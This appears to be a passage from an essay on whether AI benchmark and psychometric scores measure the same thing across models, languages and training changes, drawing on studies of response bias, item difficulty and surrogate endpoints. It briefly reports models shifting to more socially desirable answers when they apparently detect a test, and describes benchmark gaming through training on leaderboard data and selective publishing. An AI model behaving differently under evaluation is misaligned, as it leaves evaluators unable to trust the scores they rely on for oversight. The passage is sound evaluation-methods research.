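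This comparison is weaker than it looks, because 470 people differ in open-mindedness, while 100 runs of GPT-4 are more like one person taking the test 100 times. That person's open-mindedness would hardly change between attempts, so it would explain little of the variation even if the question measured it well. *Position* acknowledges that treating one model as a population is open to dispute.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, avoid this problem by treating each of 56 models as one respondent. They compare the models with 20,993 people who took the same 300-question personality test. Some of its questions are forward-keyed, so that agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates neuroticism. Others are reverse-keyed, so that agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates the opposite. They model respondent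 i's answer to question j as:

x<sub>ij</sub> = m + k<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − m) + b<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, and k is +1 for forward-keyed questions and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The response bias b is a tendency to pick high or low numbers regardless of the question. On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person with θ = 4 and no bias answers 4 to forward-keyed questions and 2 to reverse-keyed ones. A model with θ = 3 and b = 1 answers 4 to both. A test with only forward-keyed questions would give the person and the model the same neuroticism score.

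People who gave higher answers to the forward-keyed questions gave lower answers to the reverse-keyed ones, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across five traits. Among models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people.

Those shares don't show how large the bias is. If training had made every model equally agreeable, even a small bias would explain nearly all of the remaining differences between them. The size of the bias varied a good deal between models. In the ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, it was about equal to the human median for two traits and about double it for two others. The other 46 models were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The evidence against comparing personality scores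 is therefore strongest for the open models, though Meyer and colleagues found that even the leading models' profiles changed substantially with the choice of questions.

The setting can also change a single model's answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which models' answers became up to 1.2 standard deviations more socially desirable over the course of a questionnaire, apparently because the models detected that they were being tested.

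### Benchmarks across languages and model families

A tendency to agree matters less on a benchmark with correct answers, but such benchmarks can also fail to be invariant. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 models the same 250 mathematics word problems in 11 languages, and 103 models 400 questions from MMLU in seven languages. Because some languages are harder for models overall, the researchers set a common scale using the quarter of the questions whose relative difficulty changed least between languages. They then looked for other questions whose difficulty changed more than the language alone would explain.

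The inconsistency came from particular questions rather than whole languages. Some mathematics problems ranked almost the same in difficulty in every language, while others moved through nearly the whole ranking. Problem difficulty correlated 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may vary less, and some of the shifts may be too small to matter in practice. Still, a tester can't convert a Telugu score into an English one by adding a fixed number of points.

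Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for questions that favour one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, over other models of similar estimated ability. On five benchmarks, they kept the half of the questions with the smallest differences between families, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. They chose the questions using models from one set of developers and ranked models from another set, to avoid choosing questions that suited the models they were ranking.

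The overall rankings hardly changed. But among models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point, 30.9% to 47.1% of pairs swapped places on four of the benchmarks. In equally short tests made of random questions, only 11.4% to 25.2% did. On the fifth benchmark, the chosen questions swapped no more pairs than random ones. No family gained consistently. The shorter tests aren't necessarily better, because a question that favours Llama may test something Llama models are really better at. But the results show that a lead of less than a point can depend on which questions the test includes.

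Some researchers think strict invariance asks too much. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, uses an index from human surveys. That index is not invariant across countries, and its creator rejects the requirement. The objection is reasonable for claims that don't need precise comparisons, such as the claim that one model scores far above another. For finer comparisons, failing the standard is a reason to doubt human surveys as well as benchmarks.

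### When people act on the score

A score that is invariant across existing models may stop being invariant once developers change models to raise it. Medical researchers have studied this problem closely because they often judge a drug by a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement used in place of an outcome such as survival.

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice set out when such a substitution is justified. For a treatment Z, a surrogate S and a true outcome T, his criteria are usually put as four conditions:

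1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. Once we know the surrogate, the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The fourth condition resembles measurement invariance with the roles changed. Invariance holds when the group adds no information about the score once we know the trait, while Prentice's condition holds when the treatment adds no information about the outcome once we know the surrogate. The third condition concerns only prediction, and a surrogate can meet it while failing the fourth.

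The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, is the best-known example. In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed those heartbeats, hoping to prevent deaths. CAST admitted only patients whose irregular heartbeats a drug had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported the results for two of the drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

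Prentice's fourth condition can't hold in CAST. Suppose that 3% of patients with few irregular heartbeats die and 6% of patients with many die, whether or not they take a drug. A drug that moves patients from the second group to the first must then reduce deaths. But the drugs in CAST more than doubled deaths. Irregular heartbeats were still a warning sign in untreated patients, but the drugs affected the heart in other ways and could cause fatal rhythms.

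For a benchmark, the treatment is whatever a developer does to raise the score. Training a model on addition problems may raise its score by teaching it to add, in which case the score remains a good guide to its ability. But training may also teach it the benchmark's answers or the style the grader prefers. Prentice's fourth condition then fails, because the model is less capable than one that got the same score without such training.

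Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured such an effect in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies. They trained versions of a small model with different amounts of this data, then tested them on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts. The model won 23.5% of comparisons with a rival when trained with no Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of its training mix. Its score on MMLU did not improve.

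The gain supports the claim that the model handles the kind of prompts found on the site, but not a claim about general ability. MMLU's multiple-choice questions are a poor test of conversation quality, though. New conversations with people who don't vote on the site would be a better test.

Developers can also raise a score without further training by testing many versions and publishing the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models each had a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, the best score on a 100-question test would average about 70%. Arena scores depend on many more votes than that test has questions, so luck adds less, but selection can still favour versions that appeal to voters for reasons other than ability. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief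 AI scientist, as admitting that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks. In that case, the published scores didn't describe any single model that someone could use.

### What testers can check

Testers can't check whether a score holds in every possible context, but they can name the contexts that matter for a claim and check those. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* argues that policymakers should choose a weather model by its benchmark score only if the score reflects the consequences of their decisions. An official who has to order evacuations should therefore check the model's accuracy on storms separately, because a model with a low average error can still miss storms.

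Checking each context separately takes many tests. A tester needs about 1,100 independent attempts per context, or 11,000 across ten contexts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in a context's success rate from 80% to 75%.

When scores differ between contexts, the tester also has to work out whether the test or the model caused the difference. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes a study of agents that handle customer service for a shop. Their success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. This difference came from the test, because the agents' ability stayed the same. The study also found that agents succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. In this case, the agents may really serve some customers worse than others. Removing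 the questions that reveal such a difference would make the test look fairer but hide the problem, so the tester should report each group's results separately.

Prentice's fourth condition suggests checking, after each change in how developers train or select models, whether a given benchmark score still predicts the same performance on real work. Suppose a shop keeps a private set of real jobs. Last year, models that scored 80 on a public benchmark completed 70% of those jobs. If this year's models with the same score complete only 55%, the shop can no longer use last year's results to predict job completion from the score, even if the benchmark still ranks this year's models correctly.

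Medicine also needs renewed checks, because a surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another that acts differently. Repeating the check takes more work than relying on the benchmark, but the shop can run it on a few models and use the benchmark to screen the rest. The shop has to keep the jobs from developers, because if developers select models by their results on those jobs, the jobs can develop the same problem as the benchmark.
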